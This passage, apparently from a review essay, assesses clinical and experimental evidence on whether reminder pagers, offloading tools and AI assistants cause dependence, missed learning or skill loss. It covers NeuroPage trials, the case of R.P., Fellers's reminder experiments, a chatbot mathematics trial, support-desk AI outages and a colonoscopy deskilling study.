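| Tone or "STOP" text | The patient | The patient's own review of her goals | The patient |

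PEAT can move a shopping trip to the afternoon, but the user still has to go to the shop. If PEAT has left too little time for the journey, she finds out by arriving late. All of the clinical aids leave the action to the patient, so the patient learns something about how good a plan is by carrying it out. A traveller whose agent makes the bookings doesn't get this information until the trip begins, and may never notice a badly chosen connection if the train runs on time. Agents also start from vaguer instructions than PEAT does, so they have to invent some of the tasks as well as arrange them.

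Where an agent falls between planning for people and prompting them to plan depends on how they use it as well as on what it can do. A traveller still does some of the planning if the agent offers three possible routes and asks her to choose, but almost none if it asks only for her approval.

The clinical evidence supports the premise about lost practice less than this scale might suggest, because the patients who used COACH and GUIDE had mostly relied on carers and staff before. Most healthy travellers have no support worker to give them an itinerary, so when they hand their planning to an agent, they are more likely to give up practice of their own. The premise is therefore more plausible for them than for Mr M. This is an inference from how the aids work, and none of these trials measured how much planning people did before and after they received a device.

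None of these studies compares a device that plans with a cue that prompts people to plan. Fish and colleagues found R.P.'s pager more consistently effective than a checklist, but both told her what to do. Comparing results across separate trials is risky, because clinicians give the most controlling aids to the people with the greatest difficulties. The AIM trial excluded anyone whose memory was too poor to retain their intentions and the training, whereas Mr M had severe memory impairment and COACH's users had dementia. If GUIDE's users lost more ability after removal than the people who received "STOP" texts, the cause could as easily be their injuries as the device.

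A direct test would randomly assign similar people to a planner like PEAT, to content-free cues, or to practice without an aid. After some months, the researchers would remove the aids and ask everyone to plan a day and to find the faults in a day that someone else had planned. The field is some way from running such a test. Bould and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Assistive Technology for Executive Function Support*, found that most studies of electronic aids for executive function problems had tested reminders, and few had looked at other parts of executive function. They set out to study up to ten adults with smart-home, mobile or wearable devices, and expected to remove and return the device in most cases. Such records would help show whether people depend on these aids, but not whether they have missed any learning.

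## What happened when reminder pagers were taken away

Trials of reminder pagers provide some of the best clinical evidence of what people can do after losing a planning aid. Researchers gave pagers to people with brain injuries, took them back after some weeks, and kept counting the tasks participants completed. A pager only helps people remember and start tasks, so the trials can show whether people get worse at those parts of planning, but not whether they get worse at making a plan.

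### How NeuroPage works

An engineer in California whose son had a head injury developed NeuroPage with a neuropsychologist. The patient wears a pager that beeps or vibrates and shows a short message, such as "Time to take your medication". A computer sends each message at the agreed time.

In the trial reported in *Evaluation of NeuroPage as a memory aid for people with Multiple Sclerosis* (Goodwin, Lincoln and colleagues, 2018), participants chose their reminders with a relative or carer, and office staff ran the system for them. Each pair went through the participant's typical week and picked out what tended to go wrong, such as forgetting to lock the back door. They then agreed on reminders that might help and chose the wording. Participants could change the messages during the trial.

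A British health authority later set up a national NeuroPage service. Its first 40 clients were aged 14 to 81 and most often had a traumatic brain injury, according to Wilson, Scott and colleagues (2003). Their most common messages were about medication, and Baldwin and Powell (2014) note in *Google Calendar* that the same was true of 40 users about ten years later. The type of reminder matters once the pager is taken away, because taking a pill at nine every morning can become a habit, unlike going to a one-off dentist's appointment.

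### The trials of 1997 and 2001

In 1997, researchers in Cambridge tested NeuroPage in an ABA design (baseline, pager, no pager) with 15 people who had serious everyday problems because of poor memory or because frontal lobe damage had disrupted their planning. Some of a person's targets are much easier than others, so the researchers analysed the odds of success instead of raw percentages. Going from 50% to 75%, for example, triples the odds (from 1 to 3), and so does going from 80% to about 92% (from 4 to 12). By this measure, each of the 15 people did significantly better with the pager than at baseline. This is good evidence that the pager works, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement people kept once the pager was taken away.

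A much larger randomised crossover trial followed in 2001, with 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a traumatic head injury or a stroke. After a two-week baseline, the first group had the pagers for seven weeks, then the waiting group had them. More than 80% of those who completed the trial were significantly more successful with the pager than at baseline in everyday activities such as looking after themselves, taking medicine and keeping appointments. Most of them still had a significant improvement seven weeks after returning it. This second finding must come from the group that had the pager first, since the other group was still using it when the trial ended.

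People can keep a significant improvement after giving up the pager and still lose much of the benefit. Someone who goes from achieving 40% of their tasks to 80% with a pager, then drops to 60% without it, has kept a large improvement but lost half the gain. *A randomised control trial to evaluate a paging system* (Wilson, Emslie and colleagues, 2005) reports averages for 63 participants with traumatic brain injuries, which we can use to see how much they kept. The table shows the percentage of chosen tasks that each group achieved in the last two weeks of each stage.

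| Group | Baseline | After 7 weeks | After 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pager first | 47.1% | 71.8% (using the pager) | 67.2% (pager returned) |
| Waiting list first | 47.9% | 49.1% (still waiting) | 73.6% (using the pager) |

The pager raised the first group's score by about 25 points. Seven weeks after its members returned their pagers, they were still about 20 points above baseline, though they did significantly worse than the people who now had pagers. The drop of nearly 5 points suggests some dependence, but none of these results looks like skill loss.

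The waiting group partly tests whether the pager users missed out on learning by relying on an aid. Its members managed their own tasks unaided for seven weeks, much like the person in the invented example who practised unaided and rose from 45 to 55, but they improved by only about 1 point. The pager users therefore don't seem to have missed any learning over that period, though unaided practice might still help over a longer one.

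If anything, the people with traumatic injuries seem to have learned something from the pager. After seven weeks with it and then seven weeks without it, they were better at their chosen tasks than at the start, and the waiting group's scores suggest that natural recovery explains little of the improvement.

### Why people with strokes lost the benefit

In *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning*, the pager helped 36 stroke survivors while they had it, but they went back to baseline after returning it.

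The researchers suggest that executive function explains at least part of the difference. The stroke group had poorer executive function on average, and within the traumatic injury group, people with poorer executive function kept less of the benefit. The second result is more persuasive because the people compared had the same broad type of injury.

The stroke group was also older, and new habits may be harder to establish at 70 than at 30, so age could explain some of the gap between the two groups. Age is less likely to explain the pattern within the traumatic group, because the correlation there remained after the researchers controlled for the demographic differences between the groups, the most obvious of which is age.

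People in the stroke group had also been injured more recently. Their scores fell back to baseline after the pagers were removed, even though patients tend to recover fastest in the early months and any natural recovery during the trial would have raised those scores. Time since injury could still be part of the explanation, though not because of natural recovery. Someone who has been home for only a few months has had less time to settle into a routine, and a pager may work best at reinforcing a routine that is already partly established.

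Executive function is therefore the most plausible explanation, but it isn't proven. Poor executive function may partly reflect a more severe injury, which could also make a routine harder to keep for other reasons. And a correlation among people with traumatic injuries doesn't show why people with strokes did worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare stroke and traumatic injury patients with similar executive function and see whether the gap disappears. The AIM trial slightly supports a real difference between the two kinds of injury, since its stroke participants also seemed to lose more when their text messages stopped, but its groups were even smaller.

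The researchers suggest that executive problems may affect whether a few weeks with the pager are enough to establish a routine that sustains itself. Suppose a man takes a pill each morning when his pager beeps at nine, just after breakfast. Over seven weeks, he may come to associate the pill with clearing the table as well as with the beep, which gives him another cue once the pager is taken away. If clearing the table doesn't remind him, he has to notice for himself that it is past nine, remember that something is due, and stop whatever he is doing. A person with poor executive function will struggle with all of this.

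Executive problems may limit how much people benefit from reminders even while they still receive them. Baldwin and Powell describe a study by Stapleton and colleagues in which five people with traumatic brain injuries received text alerts on their phones. The two with mild to moderate memory difficulties benefited, but the three with more severe memory problems and executive difficulties did not. Because there were only five people and the two impairments occurred together, we can't tell which one mattered.

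After the pagers were taken away, the stroke group lost its gains but didn't fall below its starting level. Poor executive function is therefore associated with depending on the pager to keep the gains, but this doesn't show that the pager harms people with poor executive function.

### Reminders for people with multiple sclerosis

The multiple sclerosis trial replaced the reminders with other texts instead of just stopping them. Each of its 38 participants received NeuroPage reminders for two months and messages containing no reminders, such as news headlines and sports results, for another two months. Seventeen people had the reminders first and 21 had the other texts first. In diaries kept during the last two weeks of each period, participants recorded forgetting 9% of their chosen tasks with reminders and 31% with the other messages.

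The reminders had no detectable effect on scores on a 28-item questionnaire about everyday memory. This isn't very surprising, since some items concern abilities such as recognising faces, which a message about medication can't improve. The benefit seems to have been confined to the tasks people had scheduled reminders for.

Goodwin and colleagues report that some participants lost the benefit when the reminders ended, while many said they kept it. They took this as a sign that many participants could still remember what they had to do and needed only a prompt. But the prompts hadn't stopped, because news and sports texts arrived at the same times as the reminders had, unless a participant asked for something different. Someone whose phone had buzzed at nine every day for two months to tell her to take a tablet might well think of the tablet when it buzzed at nine with the football scores.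 The text would then have served as a content-free cue, and without it she might have forgotten the tablet.

The published comparison is also hard to use as a withdrawal test. Goodwin and colleagues chose not to compare people with their own baseline because they wanted to reduce the risk of a false positive, so the trial can't show skill loss. The 31% combines people who had already used reminders with people who had not yet received any. Comparing these two groups would be more informative. For instance, the reminders would appear to have had a lasting effect if people who had already used them forgot 20% of their tasks and the others forgot 40%, but not if both groups forgot 31%.

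### Trials in which nobody loses the aid

Some more recent studies of phone reminders did not take the reminders away. Baldwin and Powell worked with JA, a 43-year-old man with severe memory problems after an assault. He was at first very unwilling to use any visible memory aid because he thought people would think less of him, but he agreed to text alerts from Google Calendar on his own phone. The researchers expected that removing the alerts might raise ethical problems, so they compared three kinds of forgetting that the alerts targeted, such as missing appointments, with three that they didn't, such as losing his keys. JA forgot less of what the alerts covered, and two of the three other kinds of forgetting did not change.

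This is a reasonable way to show that an aid works, and it spares the patient a few bad weeks, but it doesn't show how well he would later manage without it.

*AppReminders* (Jamieson, McClelland and colleagues, 2023), a trial of two reminder apps for people with brain injuries, also measured memory performance only while participants had the aid. It randomly assigned 29 people to Google Calendar or to ApplTree, an app designed for people with such injuries. Participants used their app independently for about six weeks, and the researchers then recorded their memory performance for three weeks while they continued to have it. Participants received extra credit for completing a task without a prompt from another person, but someone who responds to a phone alert is still using the aid. This isn't a fault in the trial, which was a feasibility study with different aims, but it does mean that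 newer and more capable devices have not necessarily brought better evidence about what people can do without them.

### R.P.'s ten years with and without a pager

R.P. used reminders for far longer than the group trials required. In the first study of her rehabilitation, when she was about 50, a pager reminded her to take her medication, go to her voluntary placement, wash clothes and water the plants. Her baths had been lasting up to 90 minutes. She would wash 33 parts of her body in a fixed order, lose her place, and start again. She was then given a checklist of only eight parts, on which she also wrote down the time she took, and her baths came down to 30 minutes.

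R.P. kept the pager for about five years, then switched to an organiser, which she later abandoned. The couple had chosen the organiser because it was more flexible and might make her more independent. R.P. could programme it, and they found it somewhat useful for a time, but her old problems had returned by the time researchers reassessed her at about 60.

One possible explanation was that her brain function had deteriorated. Another was that years of reminders had weakened whatever ability she had left, which matters more for the erosion argument. When Fish and colleagues repeated the earlier tests, her IQ went from 98 to 97, and her score on tests meant to resemble everyday planning went from 13 to 15 out of 24. Individual results changed in both directions. Her memory for shapes fell from the top 4% of people to the bottom 4%. Her ability to list words beginning with a given letter seemed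 to improve, but was back in the impaired range about six months later.

These scores are evidence against a large loss of skill, but not very strong evidence. R.P. also scored normally on a well-known card-sorting test of executive function when she needed five hours to get ready in the morning. A test that can miss such a severe problem could also miss a further decline. The Hotel Test captures her difficulties far better, but she took it only at the second assessment, so there is no earlier score to compare.

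R.P.'s medication record suggests that years of reminders may not be enough to establish a habit. The pager had prompted her to take her medicine, yet at 60, some years after she had stopped using it, she often failed to take it without help. Her prescriptions may have changed in that time, but if repetition alone could produce a lasting routine, she should still have had this one.

Fish and colleagues then brought the checklist and the pager back separately. The woman's husband recorded how long her morning and evening routines took, and how many of her three daily doses she took without his prompting. She hoped to get ready within three hours in the morning and 30 minutes in the evening. The table gives the averages for each phase.

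| Phase | Days | Morning (minutes) | Evening (minutes) | Doses without a prompt (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 14 | 255 | 91 | 1.7 |
| Checklist | 14 | 249 | 76 | 2.4 |
| No aid | 14 | 248 | 68 | 2.3 |
| Revised checklist | 14 | 237 | 58 | 2.6 |
| No aid | 4 | 249 | 44 | 2.0 |
| Pager | 17 | 184 | 37 | 3.0 |
| No aid | 7 | 219 | 69 | 1.9 |
| Pager and checklist | 14 | 166 | 39 | 3.0 |

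The pager shortened her morning routine by 61 minutes and her evening routine by 37, compared with all the days without an aid. She took every dose on all 17 days without needing a prompt from her husband. During a week without the pager, she averaged fewer than two doses a day. She took them all again once she had it back.

Fish and colleagues describe this as an immediate return to baseline, which is right for the medication but less clear for the morning routine. At 219 minutes, R.P. was still about half an hour faster than in the earlier phases without an aid, and had lost only a little over half of her gain. She may have kept part of the new routine, but the phase lasted only seven days, so the difference could also be chance. A rough calculation that allows for the similarity of neighbouring days puts the standard error of the difference at about 18 minutes, so a gap of 31 minutes is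 suggestive at best.

The evening figures don't show that she lost skill. Her evening routine took 69 minutes after the pager was taken away, compared with 44 just before she got it, but the 44 comes from only four days. The two earlier phases without an aid averaged 91 and 68 minutes.

R.P.'s husband knew which aid she was using when he filled in the diary. Grafman (2008), in *Paging equals functionality*, a commentary on the study, asked whether this could have biased the results and suggested using staff who did not know the study's purpose. The concern is most serious for the medication, because a dose counted as a success if R.P. took it without a prompt, and her husband decided whether to prompt her. If he trusted the pager, he may have waited a few minutes longer, giving her time to remember. Expectations alone seem less likely to have taken an hour off her mornings, although he could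 have influenced those as well.

Based on the group trial, we would expect R.P. to lose the benefit, because she had a brain haemorrhage and severe problems with starting tasks. Her case fits the trial's pattern but adds little independent support for it, since a single patient can't show which of her characteristics was responsible for the loss.

### Why her own reminders worked less well

R.P. filled in the checklist diligently, and it contained the same kind of information as the pager messages. But it made no significant difference to her mornings, took about 13 minutes off her evenings, and raised her unprompted doses from about 2 to 2.5 a day. The pager did better on all three measures, so the way it delivered the reminders must have mattered.

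Fish and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. A pager makes a loud noise. It could also interrupt her while she was cleaning her glasses for the tenth time, whereas she probably consulted the checklist only when she paused between activities. And a message on a pager may feel as though it comes from another person, which could have made her more inclined to comply. Her husband favoured the last explanation. He said she saw the pager as a "friendly helper" and had not felt that way about reminders she had entered in the organiser herself.

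R.P. and her husband drew up the schedule of fourteen pager messages a day, including "Bath time", "Time to get dressed" and "Are you ready?". Instructions she had helped write evidently worked when somebody else sent them. If the social explanation is right, then, the effect probably depends on who seems to be sending the message at the time, not on who thought of it.

A simpler explanation, which Fish and colleagues also raise, is that the organiser gave R.P. more to do. Suppose she has to see a dentist on Thursday. To get a useful reminder, she must realise some days ahead that she is likely to forget, work out when she needs to leave, and enter the alert. If the dentist rings to change the time, she must remember to change the alert. She knew how to use the device, so none of these steps would be difficult in itself, but she would have to start each one without a prompt, which was what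 she found hard. An aid that a patient runs herself therefore depends on some of the planning ability it is supposed to replace.

We can't tell from R.P.'s history which explanation is right, because the switch to the organiser changed both who ran the system and where the messages seemed to come from. Having her husband enter the reminders in the organiser would help separate the two. If she then followed them reliably, the burden of running the system would be the better explanation, but if she still ignored them, the apparent source would seem to matter more.

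There is other evidence of this burden. Jamieson and colleagues report that people with brain injuries often forget to enter reminders or don't realise that they need to. In a survey they cite, 79% of 81 people with brain injuries used a paper calendar, but only 38% used their phone for reminders. ApplTree tries to help by occasionally asking, "Do you need to set any reminders?", and by breaking the process of setting one into small steps. Users still have to work out for themselves what they need to be reminded of.

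In their trial, 21 people watched a half-hour tutorial, and 19 of them learned to set reminders accurately. Of those 19, 14 used their app at least once in each of the three follow-up weeks. The other five did not, though once a week is not a demanding standard. Learning to operate an aid seems easier than continuing to use it, as was also the case for R.P.

When somebody else runs an aid, they have to do this work instead of the user. At the start of the multiple sclerosis trial, ten participants did not receive their messages as planned, and the researchers had to restart the trial. They also sent a text two days into each phase to check that messages were arriving. A patient who relies completely on such a service may be unable to tell a day with nothing to do from a day when the system has failed, unless she remembers some of the schedule herself.

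Within six months of the study, R.P. and her husband had dropped the checklist and added a more general pager message, "stop and think about what you're doing", twice a day, three days a week. The couple said it was useful, but nobody measured its effect. Like a "STOP" text, the new message leaves more of the thinking to her than "Bath time" does.

### Keeping a routine without being able to plan a new one

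Nobody in these studies clearly fell below their starting level after giving up a pager. The people with traumatic injuries ended well above it, and the people with strokes returned to it. The studies therefore provide no positive evidence of skill loss, but good evidence that some users depended on their pagers.

However, the pager trials are not a very sensitive test for skill loss. Most participants used the pager for only seven weeks, and an ability that takes years to fade would hardly change in that time. Participants were also people who needed help, and they had picked tasks they tended to forget. At least in the traumatic brain injury group, they achieved fewer than half of these tasks before getting the pager, so it could not do much damage to an ability they were barely using. The stroke group had 36 people, and only some of them had the pager first, so a loss of a few points could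 go undetected even though the average returned to baseline.

The traumatic group's rise from 47% to 67% also does not establish that their prospective memory improved, because a self-sustaining routine would produce the same rise. Participants chose their tasks at the start, and the researchers followed the same kinds of task throughout the trial. A woman who began by missing half her tablets and ended by taking most of them had improved at that task, but she may have become no better at working out what a new week requires, or at remembering something she has never had a reminder for.

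Researchers could quite easily test whether people had only kept their routines or had learned something general. After people return their pagers, researchers could add some new tasks, such as posting a form by Friday or arranging for someone to mend a tap. Managing 67% of the old tasks but 47% of the new ones would mean people had only kept their routines, while managing 67% of both would mean they had learned something general. The waiting group should get the new tasks too, in case these are easier or harder than the old ones.

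Baldwin and Powell describe RR, a woman with moderate to severe memory problems who learned to use a smartphone calendar so well that she applied it to everyday activities beyond her training. She was still doing as well with it 18 months later. But when she switched to a different brand of phone without any training, she completed fewer tasks, so some of what she had learned was evidently tied to the first phone.

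Routines also have a weakness that counting completed tasks won't reveal. Suppose a man habitually takes his tablet after breakfast, and his doctor now wants him to take it at noon. Without his pager, he may keep taking it after breakfast every day, which would score 100% against his old schedule. To switch to noon, he has to notice that the plan has changed and stop himself from following the old one. That takes the kind of executive control that the routine had allowed him to do without.

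## What healthy people can do after reminders or AI help are withdrawn

Patients in the pager trials had little ability left to lose at the tasks they chose, and some could not have gained much by practising. Healthy people could lose or learn much more, so studying them is a better test of the premise that an ability declines, or never forms, without practice. But most of the laboratory experiments finish within a single session, so they can detect missed learning much more easily than a slow loss of skill.

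### Practising with and without a reminder

Craig Fellers and Benjamin Storm, psychologists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested the premise in *Offloading Reduces Prospective Memory Learning* (2026). Fellers had described the experiments in full in *Effects of Offloading on Concurrent Prospective Memory Tasks* (2024).

Students sorted words on a screen, deciding for example whether baseball is a sport, by pressing one key for yes and another for no. They also had to remember to press the space bar instead if a word contained a double letter or had three syllables. This tests prospective memory because the students have to notice the right moment while they are busy with something else. As a reminder, the relevant letters appeared in bold and underlined.

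Fellers analysed results from 108 students, who each did the procedure twice, with a different sorting task and different rules each time. In one run they had a reminder for one of the two rules, and in the other they had none. Each run began with a block of 160 words that gave them five chances to apply each rule. A second block of 320 words gave them five more chances for each rule, and Fellers told everyone beforehand that it would contain no reminders.

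In the first block, students followed the reminded rule 93% of the time. Then one more word of that kind appeared in ordinary type, without warning, and only 10% pressed the space bar. The missing reminder probably doesn't explain the whole drop. On the rule without reminders, the same students' success rate had already fallen from 56% at the first word to 29% at the fifth, perhaps because they got tired or bored. The 29% is a better guide than the 93% to how they would have done on that last word if they had never had a reminder.

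In the second block, students followed the previously reminded rule 24% of the time, compared with 39% for the equivalent rule in the run without reminders. The gap is 15 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 7 to 23).

The experiment shows that students ended up worse at a rule if they had first practised it with a reminder. This is missed learning rather than skill loss. Fellers did not measure how well students followed the rules before they had reminders, so the experiment could not have detected a fall below their starting level. The students also had hardly any skill to lose, since few people have practised pressing a space bar when they see a double letter.

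The shortfall was limited to the rule students had not practised for themselves. In the second block, they scored 35% on their other rule, which never had a reminder, and the same on its equivalent in the run without any reminders. This suggests that the reminders had not made them lazier in general.

The students without reminders may not have learned much. They followed their rules about half the time in the first block and less than 40% of the time in the second. Fellers points out that the relevant words came up half as often in the second block, which would make them easier to miss. So practice may have made the students' performance fall more slowly rather than improve.

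Fellers ran two more experiments with a second block. One experiment had four rules, with reminders for two of them. The other had two rules and a much blunter reminder, the words "Press Spacebar Now" in large red letters.

| Experiment | With the reminder | Reminder missing without warning | Second block, rule practised with a reminder | Second block, rule practised unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
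| Two rules, bold type (108 students) | 93% | 10% | 24% | 39% |
| Four rules, bold type (116 students) | 96% | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| Two rules, red instruction (124 students) | 96% | 15% | 27% | 37% |

With four rules, the groups did not reliably differ in the second block. Fellers suggests that the instructions had become so complicated that students kept watching for all four kinds of word. The fact that 22% responded without the expected reminder fits this explanation. Another possible explanation is that students with reminders missed less practice, because the first block gave them only three chances to practise each rule instead of five.

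The experiment with the red instruction also included a group with the ordinary bold type. This group scored 24% and 39% in the second block, the same as in the original experiment. Its other results are nearly identical too, including the success rate at each of the five words for the unaided rule. It is safer not to count this group as a separate replication, which leaves two positive results and one null result.

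Fellers also cites a 2023 experiment by Guo and colleagues that found a similar effect for intentions to act at a set time. Participants had to press a key once a minute for 20 minutes, and some saw a timer appear five seconds before each press was due. When the timer stopped appearing, those participants did worse than people who had never had it, although both groups checked the clock about as often.

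A press article, *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills* (Setionago, 2026), makes the result sound more like lost skill. It says that students who had relied on reminders scored below "the baseline level" of those who used only their own memory, but that baseline was the unaided comparison, not the students' own earlier score. The article also contrasts them with people who had "never used reminders", although every student had a reminder in one of the two runs. It correctly reports the main conclusion, that the students had learned less. It covers two experiments, whose sizes match the two that found an effect, and leaves out the one with four rules.

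### One rule or memory in general

Missing some practice at spotting double letters does not necessarily make a student worse at remembering intentions in general. Scarampi and Gilbert tested something closer to that general ability, using the task in which people drag numbered circles to the edges of a box. Gilbert and colleagues report that using reminders earlier did not affect how well people later did the task from memory, at least in the short term.

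The two sets of results are compatible. In the circle task, the instructions change on every trial, so a person who uses a reminder for circle 3 doesn't miss any practice that would help with circle 7 a minute later. In Fellers's task, the same rule applies throughout, so spotting one double letter is practice for spotting the next. Reminders seem to reduce people's practice at a particular repeated task without weakening their memory for intentions in general. The unaffected 35% on the other rule also suggests this.

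In a second experiment, Scarampi and Gilbert first made people use either reminders or their own memory, then let them choose. People tended to stay with whatever they had been doing. This may matter more in the long run than any effect within one session, because someone who keeps using reminders out of habit goes on missing practice at the task. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment that suggested another reason people rely on reminders. People used them more than was worthwhile, but did so less when they earned money for performing well. The researchers took this as a sign that people were partly avoiding mental effort.

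Gilbert and colleagues consider fears about "digital dementia" overstated. They argue that people who warn of it predict long-term harm from short-term evidence and ignore what happens to those who refuse reminders. An older person who avoids reminders to stay sharp may forget to take many of her tablets, and may keep avoiding reminders as her memory gets worse.

This is a good argument for using reminders to take tablets, where all that matters is that the patient takes them. It is less persuasive for oversight, because the person overseeing an agent has to use some of their own judgement.

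### Where the freed attention goes

People who delegate planning might use the attention they save to check the agent's work more carefully, which would offset some of the harm from lost practice. Experiments on reminders have tested a simpler version of this idea by measuring whether a reminder for one intention helps people remember another.

In three experiments reported in *Value-based routing of delayed intentions into brain-based versus external memory stores*, Dupont, Zhu and Gilbert made some intentions worth more than others. People preferred to set reminders for the valuable ones, and their memory for the less valuable ones improved. The improvement also appeared when only the valuable intentions had reminders. This is efficient until the reminders fail. If a traveller relies on her phone for a visa deadline and on her memory for packing sun cream, she may remember the sun cream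 but forget the deadline when she loses the phone. Fellers notes that people who had been relying on the external store did poorly when Dupont and colleagues gave them a surprise test without it.

Fellers found no such benefit. Students with a reminder for one rule followed the other rule 46% of the time, compared with 51% in the run without reminders, which could easily be chance. With the red instruction, they followed the other rule clearly less often, 41% of the time compared with 59%. In the original experiment, students with a reminder also sorted the words slightly faster but less accurately, at 84% compared with 88%. They seem to have made less effort overall rather than redirecting the effort the reminder saved.

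The difference may lie in what limits people in each task. Remembering the circles overloads memory within seconds, so removing one instruction makes room for another. Spotting double letters depends on continuing to look for them, and a student who has just had an easy success with a bold word may look less hard. Fellers proposes something like this, but also offers another explanation: students with a reminder had only half as many words to find for themselves, and people are more likely to miss things that are rare. The experiments don't show which explanation is right. Checking an agent's plan seems more like looking for double letters than like remembering seven circles, so it would be unwise to assume that users will use the saved attention for checking.

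People also have to learn to trust a reminder before they stop keeping the intention in mind. In the experiment in which Dupre and Ball withheld promised reminders, students with reminders initially thought about their word pairs about as often as everyone else. They clearly thought less about the pairs and more about the main task only in the second session, after the reminders had proved reliable, and only if they had been firmly promised more. Those told that reminders had a 50% chance of appearing thought about the pairs at least as much as before. This evidence about students' thoughts is stronger than the evidence from the later drop in performance. Dupre and Ball call the comparison between 15% and 29% equivocal, because the data were less than three times as likely if the promise of reminders had made a difference as if it had not.

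In *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) compared reminders with full automation of the action. They asked 152 students to email a researcher at 7 p.m. two days later. Some set an alarm or a similar reminder, some scheduled the email to send itself, and the rest had to rely on memory.

| | Email sent on time | Times they recalled the task over two days | Confidence beforehand (out of 100) |
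|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 37% | 5.8 | 65 |
| Reminder | 84% | 3.5 | 89 |
| Scheduled email | 92% | 2.6 | 93 |

The number of thoughts students recalled is only a rough measure of unaided practice, because it relies on their own estimates. Both aids reduced it, which supports the premise that delegation replaces practice. Scheduling the email handed over the whole task but reduced these thoughts only a little more than an alarm did, so most of the reduction seems to come from knowing that something else will keep track of the time.

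Silva and colleagues did not test the students again after removing the aids, so the experiment can't show dependence, missed learning or skill loss. But it does illustrate why it matters whether an agent reminds people or acts for them. A student reminded by an alarm still has to send the email herself and can see whether it has gone, while one who has scheduled it has no particular reason to check. Four of the 51 scheduled emails did not arrive on time, possibly because of a scheduling mistake or a system fault.

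### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

People who use a chatbot may miss practice at much more of a task than people who use reminders, because a chatbot can also supply the reasoning, while a reminder only prompts them when to act. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested this with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey.

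In each session, a teacher went over a topic, pupils practised problems on it, and then everyone took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbooks. Another had a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT and would give them answers. A third had a version that was given teachers' guidance on each problem and instructed to offer hints rather than answers.

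On the practice problems, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils who had only books, and pupils with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On the exam, pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than the book group, while those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the book group.

This is good evidence of missed learning, because the researchers assigned the groups at random and one group practised without AI. It doesn't show that anyone lost skill, since the exam covered topics the pupils had only just gone over. Some of the drop could also come from pupils giving up sooner without the chatbot, as people did in the experiments on AI and persistence.

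Practice scores were a poor guide to how much the chatbots helped pupils learn. Pupils with the tutoring version scored more than twice as high as the book group in practice, but no better in the exam. Pupils who had used the unrestricted chatbot also misjudged its effect, as they did not think they had learned less. People who do not notice such a loss are unlikely to put in extra practice to make up for it.

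The chatbot got many of the problems wrong because the trial took place in 2023. A current model would solve nearly all of them, which would probably raise the practice scores further, but it would give pupils no extra reason to work through the problems themselves.

The trial measured mathematics, not planning. Of the experiments on AI help, Wu and colleagues' is closer to planning, because arranging objects under several constraints is a little like fitting a museum, a lunch and a train into one day. It found weak evidence that people improved less when hints were cheaper, as one would expect if people miss more learning when they hand over more of the work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) also found that programmers learned less about an unfamiliar library when they had AI help.

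### When the support desk lost its AI

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, found one case where people kept what they had gained. They studied more than 5,000 customer-support workers at a software company that introduced an AI tool in stages. The tool suggested replies to each chat, which workers could send, edit or ignore. Workers with the tool resolved about 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained considerably more.

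The tool sometimes had unplanned outages, which workers could not prepare for or avoid, so these served as a natural test of withdrawal. During outages, workers who had been using the tool still handled chats faster than they had before it was introduced. The improvement was larger among those who had used it for longer, and clearer among those who had followed its suggestions more closely.

A simple version of the erosion argument predicts roughly the opposite, that the workers who followed suggestions most closely would lose practice, and therefore ability, and so struggle most in an outage. Instead, they seem to have learned good answers from the tool. The company had trained it on past chats and on what its best workers did, so its suggestions in effect showed new employees how a skilled colleague would reply.

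Outages were rare, so this finding comes from a small share of the chats, and how long a chat takes is a poor measure of whether the customer got the right answer. The most skilled workers gained little speed from the tool, and the quality of their chats slipped slightly while they were using it. The outages also can't show whether workers would have noticed bad suggestions, because the tool made none during them. Still, the study followed people for months in a real job and compared them with their own earlier performance, so it is fairly good evidence that the average worker didn't lose skill, at least as measured by speed.

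### The colonoscopy study

Most of the support workers and schoolchildren still had something to learn. For evidence about established experts, people usually cite *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025).

Four centres in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel by colonoscopy. Whether doctors had the AI depended on the date of the examination, so they still did some colonoscopies without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without the AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors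 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Unlike the student experiments, this study measured people's existing skill before they used the aid. A real drop of this size would be skill loss in the strict sense and would matter a great deal to patients. But the study was observational, and several other things could have caused the drop.

One possible explanation for the drop is that the patients before and after were different. The researchers adjusted for the differences they had recorded and still found a drop, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

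Workload may have changed as well. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, noted in response to the study that the centres did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Doctors who have to work faster will probably find less, even if they have lost no skill.

The colonoscopies done with AI provide another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in about 25% of these, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. In randomised trials, this kind of AI usually raises detection. Either the doctors' skills had deteriorated so much within three months that even the AI could not make up for it, or something else had made adenomas scarcer or harder to find. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Figures from similar hospitals without AI over the same months would have helped to tell which was right.

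Even if the AI did cause the drop, it might not have damaged the doctors' ability to recognise an adenoma. A doctor used to seeing a box around anything suspicious may search the screen less thoroughly when there is no box, just as students stopped looking for double letters. This attention might come back after a week or two of unaided work, whereas a lost ability to recognise flat or faint growths would probably take longer to rebuild. Following the doctors through a few months without AI would help show which had happened. In the meantime, the risk to patients from missed growths is much the same either way.

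The study justifies monitoring doctors who use AI, but it is too weak to show that three months of using AI makes experts worse. It should carry less weight than the randomised trial in Turkey, which was about a different question.

### What separates the harmful cases from the harmless ones

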